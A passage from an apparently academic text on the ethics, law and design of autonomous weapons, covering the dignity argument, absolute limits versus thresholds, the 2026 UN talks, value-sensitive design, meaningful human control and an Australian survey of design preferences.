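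### The dignity argument

Suppose Arkin turned out to be right about the numbers. Peter Asaro, a philosopher, and Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, would still object. Asaro argued in 2012 that a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered the particular case, much as a court may not hand a capital trial to an automatic procedure. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns called for national moratoriums. He argued that machines, which have neither morality nor mortality, should not hold the power of life and death over people, and that delegating the decision removes a moment at which someone might hold back. Their reasoning can take this form:

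1. Every person, including an enemy soldier, has a worth that forbids others to treat them as a mere object.
2. Killing someone is compatible with that worth only if whoever decides on it recognises the target as a person and considers whether the reasons are good enough.
3. A machine can do neither.
4. When an autonomous weapon kills someone, the machine has made the decision.
5. The killing therefore violates that person's dignity.
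6. No number of lives saved can justify violating dignity, so nobody may use such a weapon.

Few critics deny that people have this worth. The claim about machines is also fairly secure, because it does not depend on accuracy. A system could classify soldiers without error and still not understand what it means for one to die. A machine that did understand might be a moral agent, and its owners would then be risking a person by sending it to war, which is the problem Sparrow described.

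It is much less clear that a permissible killing requires someone to consider the target as a person. Frightened soldiers shoot at movement, and some soldiers hate the people they kill. If someone must *actually* have considered the target's worth, much ordinary combat violates dignity. Heyns's point about the lost moment of deliberation suggests a weaker requirement, that someone *could* have considered it and held back. This fits ordinary combat better. But while soldiers can use that moment to spare an enemy out of pity, they can also use it to kill a prisoner out of spite, so losing it is not always bad for the target.

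Critics can also deny that the machine decides anything. The ICRC itself insists in its legal analysis that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, but in its advocacy paper it warns of "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines". One can reconcile the two statements by separating the decision to attack from the choice of victim. The commander decides that the weapon may kill people who fit a description, in a certain area and period, but does not know who they will be. The dignity argument then depends on whether respect requires a human to choose the individual victim.

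### Landmines, artillery and a safer civilian

A landmine cannot recognise anyone's worth, and the soldier who buries it does not know who will set it off. Asaro and Heyns can accept that anti-personnel mines violate dignity, since most states have already banned them. But states banned these mines mainly because they kill and maim civilians for years after a war, and left anti-vehicle mines legal. Anti-vehicle mines also kill people whom nobody has chosen, so anyone who thinks dignity is an absolute limit should object to both kinds.

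Artillery is a harder case for defenders of the dignity argument. A shell cannot recognise people, and its crew often fires at a map reference many kilometres away without seeing anyone there. Defenders can reply that the crew at least chose the place and time, and had reason to believe that enemy soldiers were there. This distinguishes artillery from a weapon that searches a valley for two days, but only by degree. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon for thirty seconds against one trench may know more about the people in it than an artillery crew knows about its targets. If the test is how closely a human considered the people at risk, it is hard to see why an absolute limit should prohibit every autonomous weapon but allow every howitzer.

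Suppose an army is about to attack a town of 10,000 civilians. A human force would kill ten of them, and an autonomous force would kill five. A civilian asked beforehand would probably choose the autonomous force. If the army rejects autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity, she bears twice the risk of death for the sake of a value that mainly protects the soldiers whom the weapons target.

Defenders have several replies. People can prefer an arrangement that degrades them, as when someone accepts bondage to escape hunger, so her preference does not prove that the machines respect her. The army has also probably not asked her what she prefers. And a third design, perhaps a human using the machine's sensors, might lower her risk without removing the human decision. The last reply is the most useful to a designer, but it avoids the question, because she could ask again about any case where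 no such design exists.

Sparrow suggested in later work that disrespect may depend partly on social meaning. People regard mutilating a corpse as a grave insult to the dead, even though the dead cannot feel it. If people see death by machine in the same way, an army that ignores their view insults them. The objection then need not depend on how the weapon works internally. But it could lose its force as conventions change, and it is doubtful that avoiding an insult is worth five lives.

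### Absolute limits, thresholds and heavy weights

Someone who takes dignity seriously does not have to treat it as absolute. Suppose a ministry is comparing two versions of a gun that guards a base. In one version an operator approves every shot. The other fires by itself at people it classifies as attackers, and over its service life it will kill ten people without a human choosing them. The ministry somehow knows how many more lives the autonomous version would save overall. Three officials all think that killing without a human choice is wrong:

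- The first treats it as an absolute limit.
- The second treats it as a limit that yields when at least 1,000 lives are at stake.
- The third counts each such killing as equivalent to 20 extra deaths, so ten killings count as 200.

| Net lives saved by the autonomous version | Absolute limit | Limit with a threshold of 1,000 | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 500 | Reject | Reject | Build |
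| 5,000 | Reject | Build | Build |

The absolute limit is the hardest to argue around, which is an advantage when a ministry is under pressure. The bottom row shows its drawback. Its defenders say that an army that refuses to use the gun does not kill the 5,000, but the families of those people may find that answer insufficient.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer defended a threshold view under the name "supreme emergency". He thought Britain could justify bombing German cities early in the Second World War, when it had few other ways to resist a Nazi victory, but not later. Korpela and Saxon's exception for countries facing destruction is similar. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary, because one extra life at stake turns a forbidden act into a permitted one. Defenders can reply that the threshold, like the boundary of adulthood, is vague but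 can still separate clear cases.

A limit that yields in emergencies is hard to apply to weapons in practice. A country cannot design and test a weapon after the emergency has begun, so such a limit lets it build the weapon in peacetime. Officers will then have the weapon available in every lesser crisis. A government that wants the limit to hold except in catastrophe may have to forbid development as well as use, but it would then be mostly unable to use the exception when a catastrophe came.

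Giving dignity a heavy weight avoids a sudden jump, but it lets ordinary gains add up. If the ministry also counts money saved or territory held, enough of these can outweigh the ten killings even when no lives are at stake. The weight of 20 also needs a justification, and saying that dignity matters a great deal does not explain why the number should be 20.

Absolute limits are also hard to apply to risks, as the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pointed out in 2006. Suppose a government forbids any interceptor battery with more than a 1% chance per year of destroying an airliner. Two batteries with a 0.8% chance each are both acceptable, but if their errors are independent, a town that installs both faces a yearly risk of 1 − 0.992², or about 1.6%. The government must either forbid the pair, although each battery is permissible alone, or let the total risk keep growing as batteries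 are added, provided each stays within the limit. Forbidding all risk would rule out every weapon. A limit on what designers may *aim at* avoids this problem because it does not depend on adding up probabilities.

### How the law of war draws limits

Under the law of armed conflict, no military advantage, however large, makes it lawful to direct an attack at civilians. This rule can be absolute partly because it covers only what the attacker targets. Civilian deaths that are a side effect of an attack fall under the rule of proportionality, which requires commanders to weigh those deaths against the military gain.

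Another rule requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. The ICRC reasons that this rule may require a commander to use a weapon that lets a human intervene instead of an autonomous one, if that is feasible and the intervention would reduce the harm. The same reasoning would favour the autonomous weapon if it harmed fewer civilians. The duty of precaution therefore protects human control only when that control reduces harm to civilians.

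States have also banned some weapons outright. In 1868 several renounced certain exploding bullets, and in 1995 states prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. With landmines, states first tried to manage the harm. They agreed on restrictions in 1980 and tightened them in 1996 with duties such as fencing and monitoring minefields. Most then decided that this was not enough, and in 1997 they adopted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines.

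The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids any use of anti-personnel mines, even in an emergency, but it allows states to withdraw. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were withdrawing because of the threat from Russia. Their governments in effect treated an absolute ban as one that a serious enough threat could override. The ban on blinding lasers has caused fewer such difficulties, and the ICRC thinks bans work best when, as in that case, no army yet relies on the weapon. It is already partly too late to ban autonomous weapons at that stage.

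### The Martens clause

No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, so some campaigners appeal to the Martens clause, a more general provision that the Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899. In its modern form, the clause states that in cases that treaties do not cover, civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience".

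Lawyers disagree about how much the Martens Clause adds to existing law. Some read it only as a reminder that customary law still binds states when a treaty has a gap. Others use it to choose between interpretations of existing rules. On the most ambitious reading, humanity and public conscience are themselves sources of law, so a weapon could be illegal even if no specific rule forbids it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice described the clause as an effective way to deal with fast-changing military technology but did not rule that the clause alone could outlaw a weapon.

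The ambitious reading requires finding out what the public conscience demands, and campaigners often cite polls. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries published in 2021, 61% of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported it. But in 2016 survey experiments by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, Americans became more favourable to the weapons when they read that other countries were developing them or that using them would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to claim that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience.

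His result shows that opposition depends on context, though a question that mentions a foreign threat is not obviously fairer than one that omits it. Asaro makes a more basic objection, that conscience is not the same as opinion. On his view, people discover what conscience requires through moral reflection and public debate, and a quick answer to a pollster involves little of either. This is persuasive, particularly because the clause protects enemies as well as friends. If polls settled its meaning, a frightened majority could remove protection from the people its army was about to attack. But Asaro's account makes it hard to establish what public conscience requires, because both sides can claim to have reflected. Polls are better treated as some evidence of widely shared moral views than as a way of making law.

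### The Red Cross proposal

In its legal analysis, the ICRC argues for its proposed treaty, which would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people, without relying on the Martens clause. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives wording for the ban on targeting people. It would forbid states "in all circumstances" to develop or use lethal autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile otherwise represents people. This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

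The restrictions on other weapons would include limiting their targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. These are much less likely than a lorry or a bus to have become civilian objects by the time a weapon strikes. All three versions of the interceptor could comply with both the ban and this restriction because their target is a rocket, even though they might kill an airliner's passengers by mistake.

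The ICRC sometimes appeals to dignity. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert who fears that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reports that in August 2026 the heads of the ICRC and the UN called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line". But the working paper's reasons mostly concern risk. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered. It also warns that armed groups and criminals could obtain them, and that police forces might use them even though human rights law permits force only as a last resort.

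These reasons suit the proposal better than dignity does. The ban would still allow an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank, killing a crew that no human chose. That is hard to justify on grounds of dignity but makes sense on grounds of risk, since a tank is easier to identify than a surrendering soldier. The ICRC is in effect recommending an absolute rule for reasons that are largely about outcomes. Such a rule can be sensible if armies would misjudge individual cases often enough, or if permitted weapons would spread to people who ignored the conditions. Unlike a true side constraint, it is also open to revision. Heller would allow autonomous weapons wherever they obey the law at least as well as humans do. If machines came to recognise surrender more reliably than soldiers do, Heller would have a strong case against this part of the ban, though the worries about police and criminals would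 remain.

### The UN talks in 2026

Governments discuss these rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent three years on a text. CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) uses a working definition similar to the ICRC's, and counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator has set the parameters of the target. The draft of July 2026 prohibited weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it called for human judgement and control. It did not prohibit weapons that target people, and the drafters had removed an earlier rule that restricted targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC asked states to add that prohibition and restriction, but still considered the draft good enough to start negotiations. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal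 autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts reached agreement in early September.

At the review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. Most participating governments said the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind.

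The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it had called for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. That directly rejects the idea that human control is a limit, because it treats humanitarian concerns as one consideration among others. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also lists Israel among the opponents. A government can oppose a treaty and still accept the limit. It may believe that machines should not target people but refuse to promise this before its rivals do. The ICRC identifies this reluctance to commit first as an obstacle to eliminating landmines and nuclear weapons.

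Because every state had to agree, the conference gave the experts only two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument that may or may not be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended this as a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

Support is broader where no single state has a veto. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records support for a UN General Assembly resolution, though such resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did with the 1997 mine ban, but it would bind only the countries that joined, which would probably not include the United States, Russia or Israel.

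## Removing a conflict by redesign or reinterpretation

Scoring rules and absolute limits take both the available designs and the meanings of the values as fixed. Designers can sometimes remove a value conflict by changing one or the other. They may decide that a value does not require quite what they had assumed, or they may invent a design that serves both values well. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, calls the first "respecification" and the second "innovation". Both methods appeal to a ministry that does not want to admit sacrificing a value, so the results need careful checking.

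### From a value to a requirement

An engineer cannot follow the instruction "be accountable". Van de Poel's value hierarchy is a chart that leads from such a value to norms for a particular setting, and from those norms to design requirements that a product can clearly meet or fail. Designers can work down the chart, or start with an existing requirement and ask what it is for. In both directions, someone has to judge, rather than deduce, that a norm is an appropriate and sufficient response to the value.

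IoF2020's *How do we adjust our solution to match new values and norms?*, a guide from a European project on farming technology, borrows an example from Verdiesen's work on armed drones:

| Value | Norm | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | People can explain the drone's decisions | The drone presents its decision tree, the variables behind each decision (such as the civilian harm expected from different attacks) and the sensor images it used |
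| Accountability | People can inspect the algorithm | A screen shows the algorithm in readable form, and outside investigators can download any changes the drone has made by learning |

A war crimes tribunal could use such records to check whether the drone had distinguished soldiers from civilians, but the records do not make anyone accountable for the attack. Accountability needs another norm in the hierarchy, perhaps that someone with authority over the attack understands the drone well enough to answer for it. The requirements would include training, time to decide and a named person before launch. Most of these concern the army rather than the drone, which is consistent with the guide's advice to change a technology's social setting if designers cannot build every value into the device.

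The original chart is inadequate because it goes straight from the word "accountability" to norms without specifying what accountability means. Van de Poel calls this missing step conceptualisation. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), a report on one of his lectures, notes that his picture of the hierarchy unfortunately has no level for it. In the lecture's example, housing for hens, the value of animal welfare leads to the norm of enough living space, which leads to a requirement of at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen. That is less than a sheet of A4 paper, so a cage can meet the requirement while the hen's welfare remains doubtful. Someone in the audience asked whether a designer who cared about hens should be designing battery cages at all. Van de Poel replied that the question mattered but that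 his method did not cover it. A hierarchy for an armed drone has the same limit, because it presupposes that someone will build the drone.

### Reinterpreting a value

Van de Poel's example of a health app shows that whether values conflict can depend on how they are defined. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control, users should decide who sees what. If it means that information flows only where people find it fitting, the app may send medical data to a doctor but not to an employer. A feature that warns a doctor when a patient is in danger would conflict with privacy as secrecy, but not with privacy as a fitting flow of information. If the designers have good reason to prefer that last meaning, they can include the warning and still protect privacy.

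Designers can try the same with the interceptor. Design A, in which an operator approves every shot, scored 9 for accountability, while design C, which fires by itself within a commander's limits, scored 6. Those scores were based on the assumption that approving a shot is the best way to become answerable for it. The designers might decide instead that accountability requires a named commander who had the time and knowledge to set sensible limits and who must answer for whatever happens within them. C might then also deserve a 9. Since C already does better than A on welfare, choosing between them would no longer mean trading one of these values against the other.

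A contractor could get the same result by declaring that accountability just means keeping a complete log. To tell a legitimate reinterpretation from a lowered standard, I suggest that designers write down, before they compare designs, what the value is for and some past cases in which almost everyone agrees it was violated. A new reading should pass two checks:

- It still counts those cases as violations.
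- The designers would accept it from an enemy whose weapon had killed their own people.

The log fails both. In the air strikes Hathaway and Khan describe, everyone involved could pass the blame to someone else, and a perfect log would not have changed that. A government whose airliner had been shot down would hardly be satisfied with a log from the enemy. The "named commander" reading does better, because it counts those strikes as failures. The American rule requiring "positive human control" of Patriot was loosely applied in practice. On the lax reading Hawley describes, the crews that shot down friendly aircraft had satisfied it just by sitting at the controls.

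The checks also limit how far a value can be reinterpreted. C scored only 2 for the operator's personal autonomy, and an advocate of C might propose counting the commander's autonomy instead. But then the officers who spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets would count as having had plenty of autonomy, provided that a commander had freely chosen the procedure. This reinterpretation removes the conflict by ignoring the operator's lack of autonomy.

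New facts can also justify a new requirement. Van de Poel notes that the safety requirements for a vessel made of plastics and composites differ considerably from those for a steel one, although safety matters for the same reasons in both.

My checks work only if people agree to some extent on what the value is for. Sparrow thinks relatives are entitled to know who killed a person and why. Anyone who takes this to mean that someone must have chosen that particular victim will reject the "named commander" reading, and no list of past cases will resolve the disagreement. Some critics also argue that choosing among readings requires the common scale that respecification was supposed to make unnecessary.

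### The Eastern Scheldt barrier

The standard example of innovation comes from Dutch flood defence. After the North Sea flood of 1953 devastated much of the south-west of the Netherlands, the country began the Delta Works, a series of 13 large projects. The plan was to dam the Eastern Scheldt, a tidal estuary. This was the best option for safety, but leaving the estuary open was better for nature and fishing. According to the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, fishermen, water sports enthusiasts and environmental groups objected that the dam would destroy the saltwater ecosystem.

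Engineers then designed a barrier with gates that stay open in normal weather to let the tide in and close in severe storms to protect the land. According to Rijkswaterstaat's *Eastern Scheldt Barrier*, construction started in 1976 and took ten years. The barrier is nine kilometres long, and three kilometres of it can be closed.

The great advantage of innovation was that the engineers did not have to weigh human lives against fish, but they still had to make some moral judgements. Doorn (2018) points out in *Values in water* that even a technical solution requires people to choose which values matter and when a design protects them well enough. For instance, somebody had to decide how high the water should rise before the gates close.

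That decision may have to change, because the engineers removed the conflict for the sea levels of their time. As the sea rises, dangerous water levels will become more frequent, and each closure interrupts the tide. If the gates had to stay shut for much of the year, the barrier would be almost the dam that people rejected. *Beyond the Barrier* (Buysschaert, 2025) already examines how far society would tolerate more closures.

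The Navy's in-flight link for the Tomahawk is a comparable innovation in weapons. It eased one conflict but, as Cummings feared, may have created another by tempting commanders to deliberate less before launch.

### Moral overload

Engineers cannot count on finding such a solution before they have to act. TU Delft's *Dilemma of Moral Overload* describes designers who want to make the world safer and more sustainable, create jobs, protect privacy and prevent terrorism, and who find that they have more obligations than they can meet. Jeroen van den Hoven, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Ibo van de Poel argue that this predicament creates a further obligation:

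1. Designers ought to do *A* and ought to do *B*, but at present they cannot do both.
2. People ought to see to it that they *can* do what they ought to do.
3. Innovation can create an option that makes it possible to do both.
4. So designers ought to work on creating that option now, so that they can do both later.

If O stands for "it ought to be that" and ◇ for "it is possible that", designers start with O*A*, O*B* and ¬◇(*A* ∧ *B*). The new obligation, O◇(*A* ∧ *B*), requires them to make it possible to do both things in the future. It does not require them to do both today, which would be absurd. PDH Academy's *Engineering Ethics* (2014), a course for practising engineers that draws on the argument, treats meeting this obligation as an important part of an engineer's job.

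The second premise is plausible because people often cause their own dilemmas. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* gives the example of governments that cut healthcare budgets and so made terrible dilemmas more likely once the virus arrived. Similarly, an army that buys drones with no safe way to break off an attack cannot later treat that limitation as bad luck.

*What Do We Have to Lose?* discusses "moral residue", the sense that a duty remains unfulfilled after someone has chosen another duty over it. If the ministry builds design A and more rockets get through, it still owes the townspeople something. It could build shelters for them while its engineers work on earlier warning.

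The argument's third premise is its weakest, because the new option may never come. If no possible design could do both *A* and *B*, designers cannot have a duty to produce one, though they may at most have a duty to try. Arkin's robots that obey the law of war better than soldiers do would be such a design, but they are still a prediction. The argument also starts from two real obligations, which an ordinary value conflict need not involve. Without them, designers may have a good reason to innovate but not necessarily a duty.

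The argument also doesn't settle what to do in the meantime. Suppose the ministry can afford one interceptor. Design A would save 10 lives a year for the next 20 years, 200 in total. An improved version with earlier warning would save 16 a year, but it needs three years of research, which will succeed with probability *q*. If the research fails, the ministry buys Design A. Waiting saves an expected 17 × (10 + 6*q*) lives over the same 20 years, which is more than 200 only if *q* is above about 0.29. If the research takes five years, *q* must be above about 0.56. The engineers who estimate *q* and the delay may also want the research contract, which could bias their estimates.

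A ministry with more money could both buy design A and fund the research, which would fit the argument best. The risk is that it will field a bad weapon and use the research as an excuse, but a duty to create a better option later does not make the present one acceptable.

### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is an attempt to reconcile conflicting values in the design of autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 promoted it as the principle that humans should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars liked the phrase but meant different things by it.

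Asaro holds that a person must decide on each individual attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda thinks it can be enough for commanders to follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they release the weapon. For van Diggelen and colleagues, humans must make all the moral decisions, while machines may only carry them out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a fourth account, which replaces the question of when a human acts with two conditions, "tracking" and "tracing". Design C fares differently under each:

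| Account | What it requires | Does design C satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asaro | A human decision shortly before each attack | No |
| Roorda | Proper targeting procedures before release | Yes, if the commander follows them |
| Van Diggelen and colleagues | Humans make every moral decision | Only if the limits leave the machine no moral decisions |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracking and tracing | Possibly |

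#### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it was their own and could respond to reasons. For example, someone with agoraphobia may see the reason to go outside and help an injured person but be unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, along with its operators and their procedures, as part of the process by which people act.

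The tracking condition requires this whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings. If the facts or the reasons were different, its behaviour should differ accordingly. For example, if commanders would call off an attack if children were present, the system must detect children when they are there, not report them when they are absent, and stop the attack when it detects them.

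Good test results do not prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. It had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had a similar fault, because its broad classification criteria did not track what its commanders wanted to hit. A landmine fails more completely, since it will still explode after the people who laid it have made peace.

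Designers can also meet the condition by simplifying the surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control on a road that keeps cyclists out. For the interceptor, this could mean using design C only where and when the authorities have closed the airspace to civilian flights.

#### Tracing

Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it, but they need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time of the crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

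The same person must meet both parts of the condition. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody then satisfies the condition, even though everyone means well and somebody has the necessary knowledge. Tracing is supposed to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just that somebody can be blamed for it.

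It is also demanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can operate lawfully where it would be used, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take it over. An official procedure can require a general to know all this without making it likely that the general will.

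*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti et al., 2021) turns the two conditions into four properties that engineers can work towards. One is an explicit description of the morally sensitive situations in which the system ought to operate. Another is that a person's responsibility must match their ability and authority to control the system. An army would violate this if it held an operator fully responsible after giving them ten seconds and no independent information.

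#### Is this a fair reinterpretation?

Tracking and tracing respecify human control. They require that human reasons govern the attack and that a person who understands the weapon is responsible for it, whereas the older requirement was that a person approve each attack. The new requirement passes my first check fairly well, because under it the Tornado shootdown is a failure even though a crew chose to fire. Design A also fails if the operator approves shots by reflex. In these respects the new requirement is stricter than the older one.

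However, meaningful human control protects accountability much better than it protects human welfare. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They conclude that this attack is under meaningful human control, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly to blame. They consider such control necessary but not sufficient for a weapon to be morally acceptable. A treaty that required only meaningful human control, without the existing rules on protecting civilians, would permit deliberate atrocities.

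### Planning, command and instructions in advance

*Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (Umbrello, 2021) combines Roorda's emphasis on military procedure with the two design conditions. At the operational level, people control a weapon through planning before the mission and command during it. At the design level, engineers build the weapon so that its behaviour tracks human reasons and traces back to people who understand it. Umbrello thinks the debate about "fully autonomous" weapons ignores both levels, and that full autonomy in the technical sense stops being a problem once both are considered.

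Full autonomy is unproblematic only if the human plan and the weapon's design together cover what happens after the last human decision. Every weapon acts within some human plan. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the decisions behind an attack into 24 stages, beginning with the political decision to go to war. But most of those stages concern general aims and types of target. Even if the plan is careful and the weapon is well designed, a school bus may enter the area an hour later.

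Machine learning makes this harder, because a system that keeps learning may lose the values its designers built into it. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore want designers to monitor such systems for as long as they are in use and redesign them if necessary. Otherwise a commander may plan for a weapon that no longer behaves as it did in tests.

Devitt's advance control directive, in which commanders record their instructions before deployment, is one way to connect the two levels. She sees it as an explicit contract. If the weapon does something unreasonable, reviewers can examine what the commander authorised and what the developers promised. Devitt proposes the framework but leaves the legal requirements and limits for each weapon to others.

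Instructions given in advance go out of date. Suppose there is a 2% chance each hour that civilians enter an area that was empty when the commander signed the directive. The chance that civilians have entered is 2% after one hour, about 18% after ten hours and about 62% after two days. A directive therefore needs an expiry time, which should depend on how quickly conditions in the area change. A directive for a busy city may need to expire soon, while one for a patrol far out at sea could last much longer. Each renewal requires another decision from the commander, and the weapon may have to stop until the commander decides.

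### Where the conflict goes

Recent work on human oversight gives reasons to doubt that these proposals remove the conflict. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) points out that tracking, the requirement that a machine follow human reasons, assumes that the relevant reasons favour one action, when they often leave several reasonable options open. An officer dealing with a mutiny, for example, must weigh justice against speed, and deterrence against reconciliation. Someone could invent a numerical weight for each reason and calculate an answer, but he thinks the precision would be fake. A machine facing such a case would need a rule for choosing, and the instruction to follow human reasons does not supply one.

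This also affects explanations. Kozlovski imagines a meal-planning system that recommends a banana rather than a pear because the banana is creamy. That is a reason for choosing the banana, but it does not explain why its creaminess should count for more than the pear's sweetness. The accountability hierarchy for the armed drone has the same gap. A record of the variables might show that the drone estimated both civilian harm and military gain, but not why that much gain was worth that much harm. The hierarchy also needs to require that the record include the trade-offs built into the system and the name of the person who approved them. Kozlovski's argument is theoretical, and he calls for case studies to find out how common such situations are. But commanders must make this kind of judgement when they assess proportionality, so such situations seem likely to arise with weapons.

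One remedy he mentions is for the machine to detect these cases and refer them to a human. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, develop a related idea for self-driving vehicles. Designers begin with rough assumptions about what people value, simulate encounters to find conflicts, show these to the people affected, and revise the assumptions. Cyclists might say, for example, that a car passing at a legal distance still frightens or splashes them. The designers then specify where the vehicle may decide for itself and when it must hand over control.

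Weapons designers could usefully copy the search for conflicts. They could simulate four alarms sounding at once while an airliner passes, and ask operators, townspeople and pilots what should happen. The handover is harder to copy, because a car can often slow down while the driver takes over, but an operator can't slow an incoming rocket. If the machine hands over the hardest cases seconds before impact, it gives the operator responsibility without control, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to avoid.

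If the ministry adopts design C under the strictest version of these proposals, a trained commander writes a directive, the authorities close the airspace, and the system fires by itself only while the airspace is closed. Accountability improves because an identifiable person understood the system and had time to think. The power to decide passes from the operator to the commander, who may exercise it better. Passengers are safe from the interceptor because no passenger flights are in the air.

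But rockets can arrive at any hour, and the town also needs its airport. If the ministry closes the airspace for eight hours a day, it has to use design A for the other sixteen, and some rockets will get through while the operator decides. If it closes the airspace for longer, more people are stranded, including patients who need to fly to a hospital. If it lets C operate in open airspace, the risk to passengers returns. Combining A and C may well be better than using either alone, and the ministry might never have found this option if it had only scored the original three designs. It still has to choose the hours, which means weighing the town's safety against the interests of everyone who needs to fly.

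## What people choose when they must trade values off

A ministry that has to weigh a town's safety against the interests of travellers could consult the public through a "participatory value evaluation". Researchers give people a list of options with the effects and cost of each, and a budget too small to buy them all. An ordinary opinion poll would not help much, because people can ask for safety, accountability and human control all at once. The method comes from public policy, and the Dutch government has used it to consult citizens on COVID-19 measures, transport and flood protection.

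*Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to use the method for military technology. Between March and May 2023, 1,980 Australians from an online panel chose improvements to the designs of an autonomous submarine that clears mines and an autonomous drone that drops bombs. They could choose at most about a quarter of the options. The researchers weighted the answers to match the Australian population by age, gender and education, and asked people to explain their choices in writing.

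### What the Australians bought

In its basic version, the submarine detonates a mine by itself if it is 99% sure that it has found one. Participants could move four sliders to buy more human control, more sonar sensors, more batteries, or more parts from Australia and its allies. Human control was the value they raised least often:

| Human control over the submarine | Share of participants |
|---|---|
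| None | 31% |
| It needs permission when it is less than 99% certain | 61% |
| It always needs permission | 6% |
| It needs permission and hourly monitoring | 1% |

Two thirds of Australians gave something up for more human control, but 92% let the submarine set off explosives by itself when its confidence was high enough. Most people chose human control only for the doubtful cases. A campaigner could truthfully cite the first figure, and a manufacturer the second.

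For the drone, participants chose from seven features. The researchers told them that it had struck its intended target in 98% of cases. The most popular feature was video recording of the bombings (40%), followed by an emergency communication system (39%), extra battery power (32%), human-assisted decision-making (28%) and geographical limits (26%). Fewer chose a clasp that lets the drone spread seeds (18%) or a mode for flying in swarms (10%).

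Many people judged the submarine and the drone by who might get hurt. They often wrote that human control mattered less for the submarine, because few people are deep underwater, than for a drone that carries bombs over places where people live. One participant wanted to be sure that the drone's target "isn't a party boat or something".

The written answers also show that participants and researchers sometimes had different values in mind. The researchers had included video recording mainly for accountability. Some participants mentioned war crimes, but more wanted recordings to check what the drone had hit, settle disputes or improve the next version. The researchers had offered human-assisted decisions as valuable in themselves, while participants mostly wanted a human to catch the machine's mistakes. The difference matters for design because a human who is there only to catch mistakes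 becomes less useful as the machine improves, whereas someone who thinks a human ought to make the decision would still want one beside a perfect machine.

### How opponents of the technology chose

Before the design tasks, 54% of participants said they supported developing autonomous technologies that can detect and strike a target, 33% said they did not, and 13% did not know. In the tasks, most of the opponents did not use their budget for human control.

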